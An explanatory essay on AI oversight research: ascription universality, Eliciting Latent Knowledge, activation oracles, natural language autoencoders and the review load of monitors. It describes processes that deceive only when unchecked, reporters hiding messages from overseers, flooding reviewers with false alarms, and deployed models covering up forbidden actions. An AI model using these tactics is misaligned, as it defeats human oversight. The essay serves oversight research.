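*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) proposes a condition, ascription universality, under which an overseer would have the necessary knowledge. Christiano described the definition as preliminary. The overseer has a helper, $A$, that answers questions. $A$ might be a large team of people working with AI assistants, or a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. The examined process, $C$, can be any computation. Roughly, $A$ has to be better informed than $C$, so Christiano needed a way to say what each believes.

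He determines what the helper believes by asking it. If it answers that there are probably infinitely many twin primes, he counts that as its belief. This would not work for a liar, or for a Spanish speaker questioned in English, but the overseer can try to choose a helper for which it works.

Asking $C$ what it knows would be unreliable, because it may be concealing something. Christiano instead considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. One way is to assume, for example, that a chess program is trying to win, and work out what it must believe about the position to make the moves it does. Another is to ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program returns 1 for 113,327, and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, then in this sense it knows that 113,327 is prime. Parts of a computation can also have their own beliefs, as when one routine arranges data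 in memory according to how another will use it.

Suppose the purchasing system also decides how much money to set aside for faulty parts. For Supplier X, it sets aside the amount a sensible firm would set aside if it believed the certificates were 90 percent likely to be forgeries. We can then ascribe that belief to the system, even if the word "forgery" never appears in its notes.

Christiano wanted the helper to compete with all of these procedures, though he did not claim that any of them finds what a computation really believes. Including arbitrary ascriptions makes the helper's task little harder, because they are easy to compete with. Someone could say that an adding machine has views on what pleases God, but nothing the machine does would make those views accurate, so the helper can ignore them and do no worse. The beliefs that are hard to compete with are the ones that $C$ has done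 real work to get right.

### The dominance condition

Being better informed cannot require a helper to be more accurate in every estimate, because true information sometimes makes an estimate worse. Suppose a die has landed on 2. Someone who knows nothing about the roll estimates 3.5, the average of the six faces. Someone who learns that the number is even estimates 4, which is further from the truth.

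Christiano therefore compares beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. In that observer's eyes, the helper epistemically dominates the process if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\,].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $X$ is anything with a numerical value between fixed limits. In the purchasing example, let it be 1 if a supplier forges its certificates and 0 if it does not, so that an estimate of $X$ is a probability of forgery.
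- $\mathbb{E}^1$ is the helper's set of beliefs, and $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ is its estimate of $X$.
- $\mathbb{E}^2$ is a set of beliefs ascribed to the process.
- $\mathbb{E}$, with no number, gives the observer's own expectations, and the vertical bar means "given that".
- $\Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)$ is a piece of information about both sets of beliefs, such as "the helper's estimate is close to 2 percent and the process's is close to 90 percent".

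The left side is the observer's estimate of $X$ after learning this information. The right side is what the observer then expects the helper's estimate to be. If they are always equal, the observer adopts the helper's estimate no matter what else it learns about the process's beliefs. Roughly, a property is "nice" if it is simple to define and someone could confirm it by reading finitely many of the estimates to limited precision. Christiano included this restriction to avoid paradoxes when $X$ depends on what the helper believes.

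Suppose the helper reads the certificates of 1,000 suppliers and gives each supplier a 2 percent chance of forgery. Twenty of them are forgers, so the helper is right on average. The process's ascribed belief is 90 percent for 25 of the suppliers, including Supplier X, and 15 of those 25 are forgers. An observer who knows these frequencies and is told both probabilities for Supplier X puts the chance of forgery at 15 in 25, or 60 percent. The left side of the condition is 0.60 and the right side is 0.02, so dominance fails.

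The process therefore has knowledge that the helper lacks, even though the process is overconfident, giving 90 percent where 60 would be right. An audit of the helper's answers alone would have found nothing wrong.

Dominance requires an observer who hears both numbers to stay at 2 percent. That could be reasonable if the helper had examined the process and found that the process's 90 percent came from misreading a date format, which has nothing to do with forgery. If the helper instead found the pattern in the delivery records itself, its own estimate would rise to 60 percent, and so would the observer's.

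A helper that dominated the agent would largely solve the informed oversight problem. Let the score for an action $a$ be $\mathbb{E}^1[U(a)]$, the helper's estimate of its true value. If the agent chooses $a$ over $b$ because $a$ scores higher, the helper expects $a$ to be better. By dominance, the observer also expects $a$ to be better, even after learning everything the agent can be said to believe. The agent therefore cannot raise its score by using a fact the overseer has missed. This argument assumes that the agent chooses the higher-scoring action, which training cannot guarantee in unfamiliar situations.

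No single helper can dominate every computation, because there are always larger computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the helper grow with the computation and writes $A[C]$ for the helper matched to $C$. A family of helpers is ascription universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$. He was mainly interested in an $A[C]$ only slightly more powerful than $C$, much as a universal computer can run any other computer's program with a modest slowdown. The helper depends only on $C$'s complexity in the idealised version, but in the practical version it can also examine $C$, for example by reading a network's activations throughout training. The overseer then depends on the tools or trained reporters that turn those activations into answers.

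### Four hard cases

Christiano tried the idea on four kinds of reasoning. In three of them, $C$ searches through programs until it finds one, $f$, that correctly answers a set of past questions, then uses $f$ on new ones. Machine learning works in much the same way.

When $f$ uses **deduction**, it reasons from axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The helper can follow the same steps and check how well the axioms explain the past answers. If they explain them well, the axioms are likely to be true by Bayes' rule (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence), and the helper can then draw every conclusion that $f$ draws.

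With **physical modelling**, $f$ sets up a simulation and reads off what happens. The helper can come to trust the simulation in the same way, but may not know what the simulation represents. If $f$ simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, we can ascribe to $f$ extensive beliefs about them, but the helper has only the positions of atoms. It needs a bridging hypothesis, a rule for which facts about atoms amount to which facts about people. Christiano hoped that finding such a rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

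His example of **alien reasoning** is a program that solves a matrix problem to forecast whether the stock market will rise. Each row of a matrix $M$ stands for a proposition, and the entry $M_{ij}$ behaves like the probability that propositions $i$ and $j$ are both true. The program imposes rules that real probabilities obey. For example, if $i$ and $j$ together imply $k$, then $M_{ij}$ cannot exceed $M_{ik}$. Among the matrices that satisfy the rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from all the entries) and reports its top-left entry as the forecast.

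Suppose the purchasing system forecast punctual delivery in this way. A row far down the matrix might have 0.9 on the diagonal and stand for "the certificates are forgeries", but nothing in the program would label it. The forecast can be excellent for years while the overseer doesn't know that the program represents anything about certificates.

An argument exists for why a matrix chosen like this should tend to contain accurate beliefs, but Christiano did not think the helper could count on it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, a version people could understand might be much longer, and he doubted that every good method of reasoning has such an argument behind it. The helper would instead have to learn what the rows mean from the program's success. He hoped that the correct reading of the rows would explain both why the matrix obeys those rules and why its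 forecasts come true. A Bayesian would then prefer it to an account that treated the two as a coincidence. He called this discussion "pretty speculative".

Alex Zhu suggested a human example of the problem in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). HCH is an idealised helper, consisting of a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often in flashes of insight he could not explain. He was once asked to find a house on a street numbered from 1 to $n$, with $n$ between 50 and 500, such that the house numbers on either side of it have equal sums. He replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. A solution is easy to check. With 288 houses, the house is number 204, and the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. Zhu accepted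 that step-by-step verbal reasoning can verify results like Ramanujan's, but saw no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions that led to them. Dominance seems to require those intuitions, because they may also support beliefs that nobody has yet written down or checked.

The fourth case is **self-improvement**, in which $C$ contains a process $f$ that designs a new reasoning process $g$. The new process may have no record of success, but an observer who trusts $g$ does so because $f$ had reasons to expect it to work. A helper that dominates $f$ learns those reasons and can use them when it tries to dominate $g$. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", of which alien reasoning is the clearest example. The two cases can overlap, because if $f$ found $g$ by trial and error, there are no reasons to learn and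 $g$ is itself an opaque computation that happens to work.

### Why a good record is not enough

A helper could try to avoid all this by treating the process as a reliable source, which is fine for many purposes. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably knows nothing that its user does not, even if the user could never have fitted the line by hand. The helper can also achieve dominance without understanding every detail of how a process works, as long as it takes account of what the process knows.

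The approach fails when a process tells the truth to earn trust that it intends to exploit later. Suppose the overseer can check some of a process's yes-or-no answers and gives 50 percent probability to "the process guesses", 49 percent to "the process tells the truth", and 1 percent to "the process tells the truth whenever the overseer can check". After 20 correct answers, guessing is all but ruled out, because a guesser would do this well only about once in a million times. The other two hypotheses predicted every answer equally well, so they keep their ratio of 49 to 1 and now have probabilities of 98 and 2 percent. Another million correct answers would not change those probabilities.

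A 2 percent chance may be acceptable for a weather forecast, but it is much less acceptable when the process can time its answer to do the most damage, or when the overseer depends on thousands of such processes. More checking of the same kind will not reduce that chance. The useful evidence is inside the process, which must somehow distinguish the answers the overseer can check from those it cannot. A helper that knew everything the process knows would know about that distinction and how the process uses it.

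### Problems with the definition

Dominance depends on who is observing, because the helper has to know every fact the observer knows. Christiano gave the example of a debate judged by Alice, which cannot be universal from his viewpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. The assurance is therefore limited to statements such as "the engineers who built this system expect it to serve its users reasonably well", and users with different beliefs might disagree.

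The requirement also causes failures over irrelevant facts. If the observer has secretly tossed a coin and seen heads, the helper still says 50 percent, and dominance fails. A commenter proposed a weaker condition:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X]] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid \mathbb{E}^1[X], \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)].$$

Under the weaker condition, once the observer has heard the helper's estimate of $X$, learning more about either set of beliefs does not change the observer's estimate. This condition handles the coin example, but a reply showed that it does not remove the requirement of knowing everything the process knows. Suppose $X$ is one of two prices, and a coin decides which. The helper and the process both know that the first price is 10 and the second is 20, but not how the coin landed, so the helper's estimate of $X$ is 15. The observer knows that the coin picked the second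 price but not what that price is. When the observer learns that the helper believes the second price is 20, the observer's estimate changes to 20, so the weaker condition fails as well.

Christiano saw the dependence on a viewpoint as a defect of this particular definition. He thought a better definition would probably use justified belief directly, though philosophers have long studied justified belief without producing an account adequate for this purpose.

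He acknowledged that the word "reasonable" is his biggest source of informality. His guide is that the interpreter must not do the hard work in making the ascription. Someone could ascribe to a pocket calculator every logical consequence of the rules of arithmetic, including theorems that took mathematicians centuries to prove. That would be unreasonable, because the calculator did none of that work. In the atom-by-atom simulation of Alice and Bob, it is much less clear how much of the work the simulation did and how much the interpreter did.

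One objection is that beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any $R$, some planner produces that behaviour from $R$. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Define a reversed planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so someone who wants the opposite and plans in reverse behaves identically, and the description is hardly any longer. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring preferences requires assumptions that observation cannot supply.

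A commenter on Christiano's post extended the point to beliefs. A system that awards a contract to Supplier X might want cheap parts and know the certificates are forged, or it might want safe parts and believe the certificates are genuine. This does not defeat the definition, which requires the helper to compete with every reasonable set of beliefs ascribed to the system, not to find the one true set. An ascription can draw on a computation's internals as well as its behaviour. But someone still has to decide which ascriptions are reasonable, and the theorem suggests that watching the system is not enough to tell.

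Even an excellent method of ascribing beliefs could fail to detect deception in a process that has no beliefs. In *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019), Evan Hubinger imagines replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table, a long list that gives the same output as the system for every input. The table acts just as deceptively, but it does no thinking to which anyone could ascribe a plan. No developer would build such a table outright, but training might produce something similar when it compresses a powerful system into one that needs less computation. The deceptive reasoning would then have taken place during training. Hubinger concluded that an overseer may have to ascribe beliefs to the training process too, and that making a finished model completely transparent might not be enough.

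Hubinger also described universality slightly differently, as a property of a single system whose explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. Christiano replied that this was probably a better approach in the long run. The forum question *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* points out that an automatic streetlight seems to meet this definition, because when it is on, it believes that it is dark and has no other beliefs. The streetlight hides nothing, but it would be useless as an overseer. Hubinger's version is therefore better suited to the process under examination, and Christiano's original to the helper.

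### How much more computation the helper needs

Christiano hoped that a helper with a budget of $kn$ steps could dominate a similar system with a budget of $n$, where $k$ is a constant greater than 1. If $k$ were 3, the helper would need $3 \times 10^{12}$ steps for a process that takes $10^{12}$. Even a $k$ of 10 might be practical during training, because a developer could run the helper on fewer than one attempt in ten and keep its total compute below the agent's. But monitoring every action of a deployed system would require $k$ times as much compute as the system itself uses.

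Nobody has shown that a constant factor is enough. A reply to Zhu argued that the helper would have to reverse-engineer the process, which could mean untangling a convoluted algorithm and developing new theory to explain why it works. The number of steps the helper needs might then grow faster than linearly in $n$, perhaps faster than any fixed power of $n$. If it grew as $n^2$, the helper would need $10^{24}$ steps for the same process, a trillion times as many as the process itself takes. The process would then be out of the overseer's reach even if it used no computation to conceal its reasoning.

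Another reply suggested a weaker rule, under which the helper flags as problematic any computation it cannot understand within $kn$ steps. This limits how much computation the overseer needs and does not require the helper to match every process. But an overseer following this rule would probably have rejected Ramanujan's work, even though mathematicians have since proved nearly all of his claims correct.

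## Reports that repeat what the overseer expects

Christiano's helper has to work out for itself what the examined process knows. An overseer might avoid most of that work by training the process to answer questions about its own knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how a developer could do this, and why the obvious method might produce answers that only repeat what people already believe.

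### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and a lot of remotely controlled machinery. People can watch the video, but they cannot run the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system runs it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

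A plan that lets a robber swap the diamond for a fake scores as well as one that keeps the robber out, because both end in a video of a diamond on a pedestal. Extra cameras would catch some of the security system's bad plans, but a stronger search could find plans that fool those cameras too.

But if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber has hung a photograph in front of the lens, its computation must take the photograph into account somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the robbery worked.

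To train the reporter, the developer collects scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, including some with obvious tampering, and rewards the reporter when its answers match people's. The developer hopes the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues explore what this training could produce by assuming that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. Each node stands for a fact, and the links show which facts depend on which. Inference means working out the probable values of unseen nodes from the observed ones. A person's network might have one node for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a node for what is at each point in space.

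The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the person's. To locate the diamond, it goes through the predictor's points until it finds the diamond, then reports whether that point is on the pedestal or in a robber's bag. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they answer as follows:

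| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond after hacking the camera | No | Yes |

The training examples all resemble the first two rows, where the reporters agree. Adding examples like the third row would not help, because the people labelling them would be fooled into answering "yes", which rewards the human simulator. Other labelling errors also reward it, because it reproduces people's mistakes. With perfect labels, the two reporters score equally, and training could produce either.

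A human simulator can hide what a system knows without aiming to deceive anyone. Suppose the manufacturer trains a reporter for its purchasing system, using suppliers that the team has investigated thoroughly. If the reporter is a human simulator, it would say that Supplier X's certificates are genuine, because the team would conclude that from looking at them. The team would not learn from the reporter that the system knows the certificates are forged, even though the reporter had a perfect record on the training suppliers.

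Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work however the predictor reasoned. They search for one through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. The situation must be possible but need not be likely, so a counterexample shows that a method is not guaranteed to work but gives little indication of how often it would fail. The researchers accept that real networks will be messier than Bayesian ones, but see no reason why a method that works on messy networks should fail on a simple case.

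### Harder training examples

One way to tell the reporters apart is to find examples that would fool an observer but whose true answers someone knows. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label the examples. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws in the camera if they looked. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer happens to check three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right.

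But a reporter could also simulate an observer thorough enough to check all 100 flaws. That reporter would answer every training question that the direct translator can answer, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

The developer could use AI assistants to teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that acquiring knowledge by training a network may take far fewer resources than acquiring it through science. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. On any realistic budget, the predictor might have learned things that the assistants could not teach.

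As a last resort, people could adopt whatever network makes the best predictions, without first understanding it. But the best network might have no node for "diamond" or "robber", and people could then predict the video very well without being able to label the events it was meant to show.

### Penalties on the reporter

It might be possible to separate the two reporters by how they work, even if their answers cannot separate them. Christiano and colleagues consider training the reporter to minimise $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ measures its errors, $R$ penalises some feature of how it works, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Both reporters have the same $L$, so training should favour the one with the smaller $R$.

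The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only needs a dictionary between two networks. This suggests penalizing complexity to favor the translator. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, while the model of people stays the same size. If the predictor represents only elementary physical fields, the dictionary has to define "person" in terms of fields, and that entry alone could be longer than the entire model of human reasoning.

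A penalty on **computation time** runs into similar trouble. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. Their imaginary people see only the number of live cells in large squares of the grid, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. To confirm that an object is present, the direct translator has to match each of its $n$ cells, which takes time proportional to $n$. The human simulator works from the coarse counts, and its cost grows more slowly. If we suppose that it takes $1{,}000\sqrt{n}$ steps, the comparison comes out like this:

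| Cells in the object | Steps for the direct translator | Steps for the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

The penalty favours the honest reporter for small objects and the human simulator for large ones. The formula is invented, but any formula that grows more slowly than $n$ will eventually produce the same reversal.

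The direct translator does have one lasting advantage, which is that the predictor has already done the hard inference and the translator can reuse it. A human simulator has to start again from the video. If the training questions required enough inference, honesty might be the cheapest way to answer them. A question that is merely hard will not do, because an encrypted message, for instance, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a suitable set of questions, and thought this approach offered much more hope than those before it. (The penalty here applies only to the reporter. Using speed to choose the whole model is a different proposal.)

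They also tried penalising reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, after the diamond's location. But what people will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. For example, a robber might tamper with the camera first and then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to see nothing wrong, though the theft is still uncertain. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then reply that the diamond is safe.

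Checking many answers against one another is more promising. Suppose that people think tampering and a successful defence of the diamond each have a 1 percent chance. When the vault's actions have a certain odd feature, the true chance of tampering is 49 percent, and the diamond appears safe in about half of the videos. For a human simulator, tampering and a successful defence explain each of these videos equally well, so it reports each one in 25 percent of all cases with this feature. It almost never reports both, because either one alone explains the video. If the two events were independent, both would happen about 6 percent of the time. An overseer who compared the answers would find that tampering and defence were almost never reported together, for no physical reason, which is a sign that the reporter reasons backwards from the video.

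The counterexample is a reporter that adjusts its answers to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues thought such a reporter could sometimes require less computation than an honest one, but called their argument "very far from watertight". Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that a worst-case solution exists.

For a developer who needed a reporter immediately, they recommended training many with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if even one reported tampering. A reporter that fails will probably fail by agreeing with people, so a report of tampering deserves more weight than reassurance from the majority. This works only if at least one reporter detects the tampering and none has been rewarded for raising alarms.

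### Answers that carry a second message

Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter for answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A human simulator's answers contain only what a person could infer from the video, so they should be less useful than honest answers, which also describe what the camera missed.

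A reporter rewarded for being useful to a second system could hide information in choices that people leave open, such as which of two equivalent phrasings to use. Only the second system could interpret this information, and a human reader would see an ordinary answer. Honest answers transmit information fairly inefficiently because they are often predictable. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 95 percent of the time, learning it conveys only about 0.29 bits on average. Honest answers to twenty unrelated questions of this kind convey fewer than 6 bits, whereas a reporter free to choose its answers could convey 20. A reward for usefulness would therefore favour invented answers over honest ones.

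Requiring the reporter to give short, mutually consistent answers removes the simplest versions of this problem. The Center's harder counterexample is a reporter that transmits information through its choice among the consistent stories that fit the video. The Center acknowledged that such a reporter might not be computationally feasible, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only if it was. But where tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts undetermined, including whether any tampering occurred.

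### What a successful probe proves

An overseer who reads activations directly, without a trained reporter in between, can sometimes reach a firmer conclusion. Suppose the purchasing system also has to choose which of 30 crates to load onto a lorry to maximise the load's value within a weight limit. There are $2^{30}$ possible loads, or about a billion. An engineer fits one probe per crate to predict from the activations whether that crate belongs in the best load, and together the 30 probes give the right answer on problems that were not used to fit them. Each probe only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, which is far too little computation to solve a problem like this. The model must therefore have solved the problem, or completed all but the last step, before the point where the probes read its activations.

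The argument depends on the problem being hard and the probe being simple. Loading crates in order of value per kilogram often gives the best load, so the engineer should use problems where that shortcut fails. The engineer should also confirm that probes fitted to the raw list of weights and prices cannot find the answer. The probe does not have to read exactly what the model represents. If a probe could recover the last digit of a large number's smaller prime factor, the model would almost certainly have factored the number, even if nothing inside it represented last digits.

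Probing could show whether training a model to withhold an answer also stops it from computing the answer. An engineer would fit the probes, train the model to refuse loading problems, and then try the probes again. If the probes still recovered the best load, that would be strong evidence that the model was computing the answer and leaving it out of the text. The engineer would need a further test to learn whether the result affected anything the model did.

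The argument is much weaker for facts that take little work to infer. A probe trained on people's labels might also find the wrong fact. Christiano and colleagues point out that even a single neuron that seems to represent "the diamond is there" could instead represent "people will think the diamond is there".

Researchers at Anthropic have built a reader, the Jacobian lens, that is about as simple as a probe but does not need a labelled example of every concept. It averages many Jacobians, which are tables showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. This gives one linear map per layer, which turns activations into the concepts they represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations, fitting a separate Jacobian to each group, and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.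 They found that the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, but called this finding preliminary.

### Models that describe another model's activations

A probe answers one question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under examination. Its prompt contains a question in English and some placeholder tokens, and the activations go in at the placeholders. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the activation from the examined model, the oracle continues with

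$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

This adds the direction of $v$ at the same strength as $h$, so activations from any layer arrive on a comparable scale.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took 10 hours on one high-end chip.

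An oracle trained this way could have the same flaw as a human simulator. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and then answers as any reader of that text would. Such an oracle would answer correctly whenever the text revealed the answer, but the overseer would learn nothing beyond what they could already read.

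Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on models with planted secrets, including 20 that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle, which had never trained on activations from a modified model, had to name the word using activations from conversations that did not contain it. It succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading internals. In another test, models followed an encoded instruction while concealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, the best method using only the model's text did better than the oracle.

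A success rate of 21 percent means that nearly four answers in five were wrong. Investigators can still use such answers, but only if they can test each one before acting on it. The oracles also did not indicate which answers were unreliable, because they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

In a harder audit, the oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after it was trained to give bad advice. An AI investigator using the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, and higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. An older technique did equally well but needed about 100 tuning trials per task.

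In these tests, the researchers know the answer because they planted it. The tests give real evidence that oracles can read more than the text. But a planted secret is always something people understand, so success does not show that an oracle could report knowledge of a kind no person has. Karvonen and colleagues add that each of their models had one narrow modification, whereas ordinary training changes a model in many ways at once.

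### Why a failed reading proves little

In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented biographies of 100 people, including each person's favourite food and sport. When asked directly, the models answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly. The oracles, given activations from a sentence containing only the person's name, recovered about 14 percent of the facts from the open-weight models. An overseer who took an oracle's failure to recover a fact as proof that the model didn't know it would usually have been wrong.

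The models may not have retrieved a person's favourite food until someone asked about it. They also did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer, so they may have stored the facts in a form that works only for certain phrasings. In either case, the oracle missed knowledge that could affect what the model did.

A reading can also fail because the engineer chose the wrong layer, had too few examples, or used a probe too simple for the way the model stores the fact. Small choices in how an oracle is trained matter too. One set of oracles had to identify whether a model had learned to treat its user as male or female. They were right 91 percent of the time with the best training setting and 65 percent with the second-best, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. An overseer who had tried only the second-best setting might have concluded that there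 was little to find.

Later work has looked for more specific failures. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates blind spots for particular concepts by training oracles that differ only in which model's activations they are trained on. These models include Taboo players. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. It takes activations from three depths, and it asks the question with the options in both orders because an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

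### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They trained the pair with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate reconstruction.

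The descriptions became more informative during training, by several measures and in three Claude models. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods. AI investigators with the descriptions also did better than those with other tools at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

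This design is close to the most popular prizewinning idea of 2022, so the Alignment Research Center's counterexample applies to it. The reward depends on what the second copy can rebuild, and the description need not mean the same thing to a person as it does to that copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. The descriptions read as plausible accounts, and the independent checks are good evidence for the cases they cover, but a plausible description that nobody has checked is weaker evidence.

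Tools like these have become more important to developers as a complete explanation of how models work has looked less likely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for practical problems during 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in use, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

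Anthropic already monitors its deployed models partly with tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

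## When checking costs more than hiding

Even an inspection tool that is almost always right can raise more alarms than anyone has time to investigate. The question about computation therefore includes what the overseer needs for checking as well as what the model needs for hiding. Every check takes resources, and finding something can take far more than hiding it did.

### A thousand false alarms for one real one

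Suppose a developer's AI agents complete a million episodes a day, and one of them contains something the overseer would want to stop. A monitor always flags that episode, but it also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes about 1,000 false alarms a day, so each alarm has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If a person needs ten minutes to investigate an alarm, the developer needs 21 people working eight hours a day to find the one bad episode.

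A more accurate monitor and a cheaper review reduce the work by the same proportion:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Hours of review at 10 minutes each | Hours of review at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 | 17 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The usual way to get fewer false alarms is to require stronger evidence before flagging anything, but this makes the monitor more likely to miss the bad episode. The usual way to reduce people's review work is to have another AI system do most of it. If that system dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the real ones, people have only about ten cases a day to read, but they never see one in ten of the bad episodes the monitor flags. That share could be much larger if the process has disguised its bad episodes, because a well-disguised episode looks like a false alarm.

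Developers already depend heavily on such filters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies published about their own monitoring. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. People review about 50 of those flagged, or one in 2,000, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the rest. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its agents' internal coding runs for review.

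Sending people more cases can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who misses more dangerous actions as the number of escalations grows. In an invented example, a monitor escalates 100 cases and includes the bad one 80 percent of the time, and a fresh reviewer recognises it 90 percent of the time, so together they catch 72 percent of bad episodes. A more sensitive monitor escalates 1,000 cases and includes the bad one 99 percent of the time, but a tired reviewer recognises it only half the time, so together they catch about 50 percent. Flooding reviewers with false alarms, one of the tactics on Yudkowsky's list, could therefore make them less accurate as well as busier.

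A team that reads 50 of 1,000 flags at random has a 5 percent chance of finding a given bad episode, but if the behaviour recurs every day, the chance of having caught it passes 50 percent after 14 days and 90 percent after 45. The purchasing system repeatedly awards contracts to Supplier X, so even sparse checks might eventually expose it, though they would probably miss a process that needs to misbehave only once.

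### Flaws that nobody can locate

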